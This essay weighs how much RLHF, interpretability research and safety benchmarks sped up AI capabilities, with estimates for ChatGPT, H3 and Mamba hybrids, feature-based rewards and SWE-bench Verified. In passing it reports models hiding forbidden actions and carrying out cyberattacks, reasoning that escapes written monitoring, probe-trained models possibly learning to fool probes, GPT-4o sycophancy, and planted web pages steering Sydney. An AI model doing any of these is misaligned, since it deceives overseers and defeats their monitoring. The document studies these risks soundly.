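FLAN and T0 were collections of public language tasks, rewritten as instructions, which other researchers had used to train models. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each and compared the results with their own model after step 1. Contractors preferred the FLAN version to that model 30 per cent of the time, the T0 version 27 per cent of the time, and InstructGPT 73 per cent of the time. The last figure best isolates the effect of RLHF, since 50 per cent would mean no improvement over step 1. The public data was a poor substitute both for RLHF and for OpenAI's own example answers, which needed only supervised training. Most of the public tasks were ones a computer can mark,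 such as classification, whereas 57 per cent of customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. A company without RLHF could have closed part of the gap by paying for better examples.

By early 2022, Google had a version of LaMDA, its conversational model, that was trained without RLHF and did not repeat itself as weaker chatbots do. This suggests that a large company could have built a decent chatbot without RLHF. It is weaker evidence about whether Google would have risked releasing one to the public.

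**Sydney** was the code name of the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. It insulted and threatened some of its users. Habryka accepted a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, RLHF made the difference between a product that a company could sell and one that it couldn't. Christiano thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Sydney also read web pages, including some that users had planted for it to find. A single chatbot whose training is uncertain and whose behavior has several possible causes is weak evidence about the value of RLHF. But it does support Habryka's more general point that a company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about its worst answers than its average ones.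 Preference ratings of ordinary answers could therefore understate the commercial value of RLHF.

Claude shows that a second company could use RLHF before ChatGPT made it famous. Habryka discounted this evidence because many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano had also named Schulman as someone who would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway, but Habryka discounted this example too, because he believed Schulman was partly motivated by safety. The best evidence of replaceability does come from groups that the original researchers did not influence, so LaMDA is stronger evidence than Claude.

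Later methods are easy to misread in the same way. Casper and colleagues list several supervised techniques with results competitive with RLHF. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In one summarisation test, it won 61 per cent of comparisons with reference summaries, while RLHF's usual algorithm won 57 per cent. DPO shows that companies no longer need the original method. But its inventors started from the mathematics of RLHF, so its success is very little evidence of how soon companies would have had a good alternative if nobody had worked on RLHF.

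Christiano expected companies to develop RLHF once it mattered commercially, but thought starting early was valuable because the next stage of safety research could begin sooner. Habryka objected that people had defended RLHF research to him both as work that would otherwise not happen and as work that would happen anyway. The argument for starting early resolves this inconsistency only if the next stage did benefit. Christiano admits that this went worse than he had hoped. He had expected methods such as debate to start working on fairly small language models, but underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked with smaller models.

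The direct gain in capabilities depends on whether others would have developed RLHF anyway. If they would have developed it, or something as good, by the end of 2024, the 11 days in the GPT-4 example fall to zero. Only the lasting effects would remain, such as extra chips bought with money that ChatGPT attracted, or ideas that led to further advances.

### From RLHF to reasoning models

The most important further advance would be reasoning models, which developers also train by reinforcement learning. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) traces the development from InstructGPT, through AI feedback and DPO, to current training that combines preferences with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward is one that a program can check, for instance by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the correct one. RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards are also mathematically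 similar, and *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* treats them as one family.

But reasoning models can be trained without the part of RLHF that was new. Türkoğlu describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without example answers or human preferences, using simple rules to check whether each answer was correct and in the right format. During training, the model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, a gain more than five times as large as that on any exam in the GPT-4 table.

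This suggests that DeepSeek needed a capable base model, problems with checkable answers and a way to do reinforcement learning on a large language model. RLHF research contributed to the last of these. Irving's team had to build a lot of new software to train language models with reinforcement learning, and OpenAI then had several years of practice at it. The algorithms also have origins outside RLHF research. InstructGPT used PPO, a general reinforcement learning method that its inventors did not design for language models or human feedback.

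The quality of base models may also have limited how soon reasoning models could be developed. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tested reinforcement learning on models at early stages of their original training. The more often a model could already find the right answer to a maths problem within several attempts, the better it did after reinforcement learning. If reasoning models depended on strong base models, earlier experience with RLHF would have brought them forward only slightly. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning on maths left scores on six general benchmarks essentially unchanged, while supervised training lowered them by 4–8 points on average.

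Nobody has measured how much sooner reasoning models arrived because of RLHF. If it was a few months, most of that speedup will still disappear by the time powerful AI arrives, for the same reason as before. Developers may keep only the extra progress they made by using reasoning models in their own research during those months. This is a reason for a funder to raise the upper end of the range, but not to add a separate figure.

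### A range for RLHF

The table combines the two estimates for ChatGPT with two views of how much of its effect was due to RLHF. Habryka put the share at half or more. Christiano gave no share, so 10 per cent is an assumption meant to fit his view that supervised training would have worked nearly as well.

| Estimate for ChatGPT | RLHF responsible for 10% | RLHF responsible for 50% |
|---|---|---|
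| Christiano: 1–4 weeks | 1–3 days | 4–14 days |
| Habryka: 8–16 weeks | 6–11 days | 4–8 weeks |

A reasonable range for the acceleration caused by RLHF is therefore one day to eight weeks, with a central guess of about one week. Christiano's estimate of his own effect is near the bottom of this range. He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days. He thinks the more serious case against safety researchers in that period concerns their part in training large language models rather than their work on RLHF.

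One week is a lot for a single line of safety research, given that the previous section's upper estimate for the whole field was 2.6 weeks over five years. RLHF is a rare success that makes an average misleading, and its path to a hugely popular product is a poor guide to what an ordinary alignment project will do. One week is a small loss if alignment succeeds because of RLHF, as at level 2, but RLHF brings no such benefit at level 1.

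The compute-equivalent gain barely affects this range, even though it is the most striking number in the literature. The result depends mainly on how well a chatbot with only supervised training would have sold. If it would have been nearly as popular, the loss from RLHF was a few days at most on Christiano's figures. The next largest uncertainty is whether ChatGPT created a race between companies or merely started it a few months early. Records of what Google and Microsoft were planning in 2022, and of why they had not yet released their own chatbots, would be far more useful than better benchmarks, which would not answer either question.

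## Applying the method to interpretability and model training

RLHF changes a model directly. Interpretability produces knowledge about models, so it speeds up AI progress only when somebody uses that knowledge to build or train a better one. Developers could do this in four ways:

- If they know which operation inside a network does an important job, they can design a cheaper component that does the same job.
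- If they can see why a model makes a mistake, they can repair the cause instead of trying changes until one works.
- If they can see which parts of the network a training example exercises, they can choose examples that teach the model more.
- If a network's internal activity shows that an answer is probably wrong, they can train on that signal where checking answers would be expensive.

The best-documented case is about architecture. It starts with safety research at Anthropic in 2022 and leads to models that companies released in 2025 and 2026, but interpretability contributed less at each step.

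### Induction heads

Transformers process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Their attention heads let each token take in information from earlier ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that continues repeated patterns. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The heads work in two steps:

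1. One head copies information from each token to the next, so "sat" now carries the information that it came after "cat".
2. At the final "cat", a head in a later layer looks for tokens that came after an earlier "cat". It finds "sat" and makes the model more likely to write "sat" next.

The head in step 2 is the induction head. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never appeared together in training. It is a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model uses information from the prompt without changing its weights.

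Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. They followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. The models gained most of their in-context learning during a short early period, just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different point, in-context learning improved at that point instead. Switching off induction heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but for large models the evidence was mainly correlational.

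Olsson and colleagues were motivated by safety. They hoped reverse-engineering networks would help people fix current safety problems and anticipate later ones. They also thought in-context learning deserved study because it makes a model's behaviour after a long prompt harder to predict.

Researchers still study induction heads. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed that how long one takes to form during training grows with the square of the input length. A result like this might eventually help developers plan training, but it comes from a minimal task and a modified transformer.

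### How induction heads informed H3

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. State space models instead pass a fixed-size memory from one token to the next, so they need much less computation for long texts. In 2022 they were still clearly worse than transformers at language.

To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022) took two small tests from the work on induction heads. In the induction test, a model must recall the token that followed a special marker. In associative recall, it sees pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and must answer "2" when "a" appears again. Attention scored 100 per cent on both. Gated State Spaces (GSS), a state space model designed for language, scored 6.8 per cent on the induction test, where guessing would score 5 per cent, and 78 per cent on associative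 recall, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models could not remember a token after a particular event or compare tokens across a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One part of H3 holds the last few tokens and shifts them along by one place at each step. Another part can hold information for the whole text. H3 compares tokens through multiplications between these parts. In the example, it stores the "2" because the token before it was "a", and brings it back when "a" returns. H3 scored 100 per cent on the induction test and 99.8 per cent on recall.

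Interpretability research contributed the tests and a reason to think they mattered for real language, and it suggested part of the solution. Fu and colleagues sketch how two attention layers could solve associative recall, following the construction by Olsson and colleagues, and the first of those layers does approximately what H3's shift does. The rest came from outside interpretability. State space models are much older than language models, the multiplications came from a form of attention that needs less compute, and Fu and colleagues credit associative recall to a 2016 paper on neural-network memory. They also wrote software, unrelated to induction heads, that ran state space models faster on modern chips.

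The table shows how well models of about 125 million parameters predicted ordinary web text. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| GSS, no attention | 24.0 |
| H3, no attention | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 was 3 points better than GSS. With two attention layers in each model, it was only 0.2 points better, probably because attention already supplied the ability to recall. The smaller figure better reflects H3's practical value, because H3 needed the attention layers to be competitive. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, a 125-million-parameter H3 model averaged 40.4 per cent without attention and 53.9 per cent with it.

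These results allow a rough estimate of H3's compute-equivalent gain. In another experiment, an H3 hybrid (a model that combines H3 with attention layers) did as well after 10 billion tokens of training as a transformer of the same size did after 15 billion. If each token took the same amount of compute, the hybrid's gain was about 1.5. But GSS with attention had already beaten the transformer by 0.8 points, compared with the H3 hybrid's 1.0. That leaves about a fifth of the gain for H3's design, or a factor of 1.08 (1.5<sup>0.2</sup>). If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, this equals about one week of growth.

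Like other results of this conversion, one week is an upper limit, and it makes no allowance for replaceability.

### From H3 to the hybrids of 2026

The next design, Hyena, generalised H3. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) again used recall and induction tests, which they described as grounded in interpretability, to identify what makes attention effective. Their model replaced attention altogether. At 335 million parameters, it matched a transformer's perplexity with 20 per cent less training compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25. It was also about 100 times as fast as optimised attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but this speed came from the fast Fourier transform, a standard mathematical method.

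Mamba has been more influential. Gu and Dao (2023) built its block partly from H3's and used induction heads as one of two tests to guide the design. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba solved the induction test perfectly on sequences of a million tokens, while no other method worked beyond twice the training length.

The improvement came mainly from selection, which lets the current token determine what the model stores and ignores. In the other test, selective copying, a model must remember some tokens and ignore irregularly spaced distractions. The table shows the effect of selection separately from that of H3's surrounding design.

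| Design | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| Plain state space layer | 18.3% | 97.0% |
| The same layer inside an H3 block | 57.0% | 99.7% |

Selection alone solved most of the problem, and H3's design then added only 2.7 points. Gu and Dao show that the gates of older recurrent networks are a special case of selection, and the selective copying task adapts an older memory test. So interpretability helped them see what was missing, but the main part of the solution came from other work. *Mamba* also reports that an H3 hybrid with 2.7 billion parameters averaged 58.0 per cent on a set of common-sense and language tests, slightly below a similar-sized transformer at 59.1 per cent. Mamba averaged 63.3 per cent.

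Later designers kept the tests but used little else from interpretability. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) used recall and other small tasks to choose between designs. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) points out that comparisons of architectures on such tasks had not used causal interventions, in which researchers change a network's internals to see what each part does. Much of this "mechanistic" work therefore tested behaviour on small problems, and designers could have run those tests without knowing how attention solves the problems.

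By late 2025, companies were building large models this way. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family made mostly of Mamba-2 layers and specialised subnetworks called experts, with only a few attention layers. Its smallest model generated text 3.3 times as fast as a similar-sized transformer from Alibaba's Qwen family. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that a 550-billion-parameter version roughly matched leading open models in accuracy while running 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast. The hybrid design explains only part of this speedup, because NVIDIA used different serving software for the rival models and Ultra also gains speed by predicting several tokens at once. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the Qwen comparison models are hybrids too.

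Hybrids are therefore a commercial success, particularly for AI agents that work through long histories. But the GSS hybrid, which did not draw on H3, already kept a few attention layers. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) says that selection replaced H3's fixed construction a year after H3 appeared. Modern hybrids would probably look much the same if nobody had discovered induction heads, though they might have arrived somewhat later.

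### Disagreements about the danger

The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* treats H3 and Hyena as the first real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. It says the two papers "will probably not shorten AI timelines much", because this type of architecture seemed unlikely to become the state of the art. The success of hybrids makes that reason look weaker now, but the conclusion still looks sound because most of what made hybrids successful did not come from interpretability.

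The author still took the risk more seriously after seeing the example. People who replied disagreed about how far to generalise from it. One said earlier researchers had also credited interpretability for improvements, but none of those improvements had contributed to the best models. Another answered that interpretability had produced just as few improvements in alignment, and that far more papers used it for capabilities. This person expected most general discoveries to help capabilities first, because more people work on capabilities and the problems are easier, and recommended studying models' values specifically.

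A third person questioned the step from "easier" to "helped more". If there are many ways to improve capabilities, one more may be worth little, while a single workable approach to a hard alignment problem could be worth a lot. The H3 case fits this objection, because developers had several other ways to make models efficient. A broad discovery can also expose problems that nobody knew to look for, which gives it an advantage over targeted work, though a smaller one if alignment is easy.

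In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares supports interpretability research and guesses that the field is not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expects most of the danger to come later, and he wants researchers to keep such insights private once they begin to find them.

One reply is that the past may be a poor guide. Most architectural advances have come from trying many changes and keeping the ones that worked. This gets harder as models become more expensive to train, so capabilities researchers may rely more on interpretability.

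Dan Hendrycks makes the more reassuring claim that no leading model has owed its accuracy to interpretability. The history of H3 is consistent with this, but accuracy is only one kind of gain. Nemotron 3 Ultra is faster at roughly equal accuracy, which lets a company run more agents on the same chips. Outsiders also can't check Hendrycks's claim for models whose developers keep their methods secret.

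Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that analysis has improved models many times. He is defending the field against people who call it useless, so he counts these improvements as successes. His examples include:

- a 2013 method for seeing what image classifiers respond to, which its inventors used to find a better classifier;
- the discovery of induction heads, which led to H3 and a later model called BASED;
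- register tokens, extra inputs that improved image-processing transformers;
- studies of how transformers represent word order, which helped them handle much longer texts;
- studies of attention sinks.

Attention sinks are tokens, often at the start of a text, that receive a large share of attention even when they carry little meaning. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere. Potts says that sustained study of attention, including these sinks, has led to many fundamental improvements. He accepts that much of this work was informal analysis rather than the structured kind most associated with interpretability.

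Most of these examples are weak evidence about safety research. The 2013 method predates nearly all work on language model safety, and making image classifiers more accurate or transformers better at long texts is ordinary capabilities research. The study of induction heads is the only clear exception. Potts advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety" and says it has not yet come close to making AI safer. He cites the time GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. OpenAI detected the fault from the model's behaviour and corrected it by changing its training and instructions, apparently without analysing the model's internals.

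His examples do show that understanding a network can help researchers build a better one. They also show that capabilities researchers already do this kind of analysis for their own reasons, so a safety researcher's contribution is easier to replace.

### Choosing training data by internal features

Recent research uses interpretability more directly, by changing how developers train existing architectures. Much of it relies on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features. Many features correspond to concepts that people can name. *Follow the Features* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises:

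‖*x* − D(E(*x*))‖² + α × Σ|E(*x*)<sub>*i*</sub>|

Here *x* is the model's activity, E converts it into features, and D reconstructs the activity from them. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features at once. Safety researchers did much to develop these tools for language models, but sparse coding is an older idea that comes partly from neuroscience.

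*Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used such features to organise reinforcement learning. Its method measures which features each training problem activates and how training on the problem would change them. It uses these measurements to choose which problems to use, when to use them and which to group together. On a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, the method improved average accuracy by 3.1 per cent over GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and reached a target accuracy with 42 per cent fewer training steps.

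If each step uses the same amount of compute, 42 per cent fewer steps is a 1.7-fold compute saving, but only for reinforcement learning on mathematics. Suppose reinforcement learning uses half of a leading model's training compute, and the saving holds at that scale. Total compute then falls by 21 per cent, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.27, which is equivalent to 22 days of progress if effective compute grows 50-fold a year. If mathematics is one of ten equally important abilities and the others gain nothing, the average gain across abilities is 2.2 days. A one-in-ten chance that leading developers adopt the method reduces the expected gain to about five hours. The assumptions about compute, abilities and adoption are invented, and the estimate leaves out the resources needed to analyse the features.

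*Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) and *H-MSAE* (2026) use features to choose a varied set of examples for teaching a model to follow instructions. A funder should check the baselines in such work. *H-MSAE* cites an earlier paper that claims in its title that random selection is "almost all you need". If that is right, a method could beat a poor way of choosing data and still save a developer nothing compared with random selection.

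### Using internal features as rewards

Interpretability might add more by providing rewards for tasks that a program can't mark. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tested this at the interpretability company Goodfire. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, or false claims, in Google's Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters. Their method had four steps:

1. Gemma answered questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web and marked each claim as supported or not.
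2. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read Gemma's internal activity, to predict these marks. Other probes learned to predict whether Gemini would accept a correction or retraction.
3. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. The probes scored any correction or retraction, using a frozen copy of the original model.
4. Reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely. The reward also depended on whether the response was readable and on topic.

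The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58 per cent, but the trained model alone accounts for only 10 percentage points. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into the text while the model was still writing, which made it hallucinate less in what followed. The remaining 13 came from the corrections themselves. These figures depend on generating 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and keeping the best.

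The trained system achieved a 31 per cent reduction without inserting corrections into the text. The untrained baseline achieved roughly the same reduction with the probes attached and its own corrections inserted. Much of the benefit therefore came from monitoring the model, without any new training.

Training did not improve general capabilities. The average score across the ten standard tests that Prasad and colleagues report was 63.4 per cent both before and after training, and the score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell by 2 points. By this method's measure, the direct spillover was about zero, although a model that makes fewer false claims is more useful.

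The lower cost could matter more. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search. With 256 corrections to choose from, the probes also did nearly 15 percentage points better at selecting them than Gemma did by grading its own. If such cheap rewards worked for scientific judgement or long research projects, they could extend reinforcement learning to abilities that developers now struggle to train. Prasad and colleagues already suggest using them to shorten a model's reasoning without reducing its performance.

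There are two reasons to doubt that this will happen easily. First, a probe can only detect what the network already represents, so it may help a model use existing knowledge without adding more. Second, the probes in this experiment were trained using a stronger model with web access. A company training the world's best model has no stronger model to use, though it could pay experts or use more compute for checking.

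The method may also reduce the safety benefit of interpretability. A model trained against a probe might learn to fool it, which would make the probe less useful for detecting bad behaviour. Prasad and colleagues found no sign of this with their frozen copy, but say more training might change the result.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in priorities that affects both the benefits and the spillovers of its work. For years, its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and explaining how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down, and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour.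 It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

Part of the reason is that monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning may become less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported a similar loss of transparency from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also needs to explain real incidents, including cases where its models carried out cyberattacks on people and systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

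Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains. These changes should lead to fewer discoveries like induction heads, which came from trying to understand transformers in general. A monitor that detects deception is much less useful to capabilities researchers than discoveries of that kind. But tools for finding the causes of bad behaviour could also help developers find the causes of poor performance, so the capability gains from these tools may grow.

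The change also makes the safety benefit depend more on how hard alignment is. At the easy levels, there is little hidden misalignment for a monitor to detect, so the main benefit would be evidence that alignment is easy.

### The size of the spillover so far

A reasonable range for the acceleration from interpretability up to the end of 2026 is zero to one week, with a central guess of about one day. The upper end gives H3 full credit for its share of the small hybrid's efficiency gain and assumes that nobody would have replaced it. But selection replaced H3's approach within a year, so little of its direct effect is likely to last. The remaining effects may be the widespread use of recall tests and experience with efficient architectures.

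The central guess of one day also includes several training methods about as valuable as the one from Jing and colleagues, each speeding up capabilities by roughly five hours. It adds almost nothing for feature rewards, which have not yet improved general capabilities, or for fault-finding, which has no documented gain to a leading model. One day is about a seventh of the central estimate for RLHF. If each week of acceleration adds 0.01 percentage points of risk, as in the earlier invented example, a day adds about 0.0014 points. If interpretability research as a whole provides even modest evidence about how difficult alignment is, that benefit could outweigh the added risk.

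The estimate is more uncertain for recent work than for H3. Closed developers may already use internal features to choose data or give rewards without saying so. A funder should raise the estimate if:

- a leading developer reports using one of these methods in its main training runs;
- a method saves compute on large models and many kinds of task, compared with random selection and other strong baselines;
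- feature rewards improve abilities such as research or planning, using labels that don't come from a stronger model;
- designers begin to use causal studies of large networks to choose architectures, and those designs beat the ones they find by trial and error.

Evidence that feature rewards improve research ability should change the estimate most. A training signal for research that takes few resources to produce could improve the models that developers use to build later models, which could accelerate AI development far more than interpretability has so far.

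## Applying the method to safety evaluations that developers train towards

Like interpretability research, an evaluation speeds up AI progress only when developers use the results, or copies of the test, to build better models. This can happen even if the test's designers only wanted to know how dangerous models were becoming.

### How a test becomes a target

"Better at programming" is too vague a goal to work towards directly, but a benchmark turns it into a number. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend making benchmarks partly because good ones make research goals concrete and tractable, and get many people working on the same problem. They want this to happen for safety, but benchmarks work just as well for reasoning or coding.

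A numerical score also makes training choices easy to compare. A developer can train two versions of a model on different data, run both on the test and keep the one that scores higher. Without the test, the developer would take longer to find out which data helped.

Developers can also copy the format of a test to make training tasks. A reinforcement learning task consists of a prompt and a grader, usually a program, that scores each attempt. Benchmark tasks have the same two parts. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people about training environments, the simulated workplaces in which models practise. Developers use these environments for both training and benchmarking. An employee of one company that builds them guessed that the company got 10 to 20 times as many requests for training as for benchmarks.

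Training tasks have to be difficult but possible, because a model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts get the same score. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed in at least 2–3 per cent of its attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes about 70 per cent of the time. A new benchmark that the best models are only beginning to solve therefore shows developers roughly which tasks are most worth training on.

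High scores may also attract customers and investors, but the evidence is weaker. One researcher at a leading developer says ordinary users choosing between models do not know or care about benchmark results. Investors may care more, though it is hard to tell how much they respond to a score rather than to the product.

### Where the tests came from

People who work on AI safety made or improved several of the best-known benchmarks.

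| Test | Who made it | What it was for | How developers used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (2020) | Dan Hendrycks and others | Measuring knowledge of 57 subjects | As a headline score for new language models |
| MATH (2021) | Hendrycks and others | Measuring mathematical problem-solving | For testing and training, since it includes 7,500 training problems with worked solutions |
| GPQA (2023) | David Rein and others | Research on supervising models that know more than their supervisors | As a headline score for scientific reasoning |
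| SWE-bench Verified (2024) | OpenAI and the academics behind SWE-bench | Tracking how well models could act on their own | As a headline score for coding |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Testing expert knowledge after models had mastered MMLU | As a headline score for reasoning models |
| Time horizons (2025) | METR, a nonprofit evaluator | Tracking how close AI is to speeding up its own development | Mostly as a way for outsiders to compare models |

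MMLU and MATH are ordinary capability tests, and Hendrycks's other work on safety is a weak reason to call them safety research. GPQA has a clearer safety purpose. Its questions are so hard that skilled people from other fields got only about a third of them right, even with the internet, so researchers can use it to study how people might supervise a model whose answers they can't check. But developers also wanted a hard science test. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein says that models have now mostly saturated GPQA, meaning they score about as high as anyone could reasonably expect.

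*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person with suitable expertise. Rein says METR concentrates on software, cybersecurity and AI research because it worries most about AI taking over the work of improving AI. These are also the skills that AI companies most want their models to have.

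### SWE-bench Verified from launch to retirement

Academics released the original SWE-bench in 2023. Each problem comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report or request and the project's code, and has to write a fix. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set passes only if the fix works, and the other checks that the fix has not broken anything else.

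OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, its system for tracking catastrophic risks. Autonomous software engineering was a key part of the framework's "Medium" level of risk from model autonomy. But some of the problems were impossible to solve, so the test understated models' abilities. In one case, the fix had to produce a warning with exact wording that the problem description never mentioned.

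OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that the company hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 problems from SWE-bench. They rejected 68.3 per cent, and OpenAI selected 500 of the rest. With the best open-source scaffold, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, GPT-4o scored 16 per cent on the original test and 33.2 per cent on the new one. The new set contained a larger share of easy problems, but GPT-4o also did better among problems of similar difficulty, as we would expect if the developers had removed impossible ones.

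| Date | Leading score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | 33.2% |
| August 2025 | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | 80.9% |

There is good evidence that developers worked towards the test. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, calls SWE-bench one of the benchmarks that AI companies "love to list" when they release models. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments had started with simple tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified and were moving towards realistic workplaces with project-management tools. Prime Intellect, which supplies training software, offers about 198,000 software engineering tasks as ready for both evaluation and training, compared with 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

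But developers were already trying to beat the original test before OpenAI's safety team made a cleaner version. In early August 2024, the best agents scored 20 per cent on the original and 43 per cent on an easier selection called SWE-bench Lite. Much of the early progress came from better scaffolds. GPT-4 scored 2.7 per cent on SWE-bench Lite with an early scaffold and 28.3 per cent with a later one.

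OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the remaining problems were unfair. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the whole test. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6 per cent, so a score of 80.9 per cent left little to measure.

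The second reason is contamination, as models had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the official fix or details of the wording for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the problem description did not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

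### How much of the improvement was real

If contamination explained most of the rise in scores, the benchmark can't have caused much real progress. There was certainly a lot of contamination. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 32.67 per cent of successful fixes involved a solution already in the problem's text or comments.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of how much this matters. It disguises the code projects in SWE-bench Verified by rewording problem descriptions, changing names, reordering files and rewriting code near the fault, while keeping the fault and the program's behaviour the same. The share of problems that the four tested models solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Changing the names had the largest effect.

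Chen and colleagues also checked whether the disguise simply made the problems harder. They applied the same disguise to problems reported after the models' release. The models took more steps to solve these but solved about as many as they did without it. This suggests that most of the drop on SWE-bench Verified came from losing familiar clues.

The leading score rose by 47.7 points between August 2024 and February 2026. If familiarity added 14.4 points to the later score and nothing to the earlier one, the real improvement was 33.3 points, or about 70 per cent of the total. This estimate is rough because Chen and colleagues mostly tested smaller models than those with the highest scores.

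*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern after removing problems whose solutions were probably in a model's training data. On tasks that take a developer one to four hours, the success rates of the top ten entries fell by more than a fifth. The drop was 40 per cent for entries from 2023 but 5 per cent for those from 2025, so newer models seem to rely less on memory and more on skill.

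OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If that estimate is right, sound tasks could contribute at most about 70 points, so at least about 10 of the 80.3 points came from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix. Training towards such tests can even slow progress, because developers may choose methods that exploit the tests' flaws.

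### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is an example of a developer paying for a test of its own models. Epoch AI released it in November 2024 as a set of very hard, mostly unpublished problems by professional mathematicians. Leading models solved less than 2 per cent. A month later, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25 per cent. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians had not known this. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems or solutions.

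Even if OpenAI kept this promise, it could still use the problems to compare training methods, which other developers could not do. The writer Benjamin Todd reported in October 2026 that models had reached 94 per cent. AI systems have also proved theorems that no human had proved, so most of this gain must reflect real ability.

The benchmark is much less likely to have caused the gain. OpenAI wanted a hard mathematics test and could afford one, so it would probably have paid somebody else to make it if Epoch AI had refused. Epoch AI's choice mainly affected who made the test and how much outsiders learned from it.

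### Whether the tests caused the progress

An ideal study would compare a skill that has a popular public test with a similar skill that doesn't. If the first improved faster, the test might be the reason. Nobody has a good estimate of this kind, partly because progress on a skill is hard to measure without testing it.

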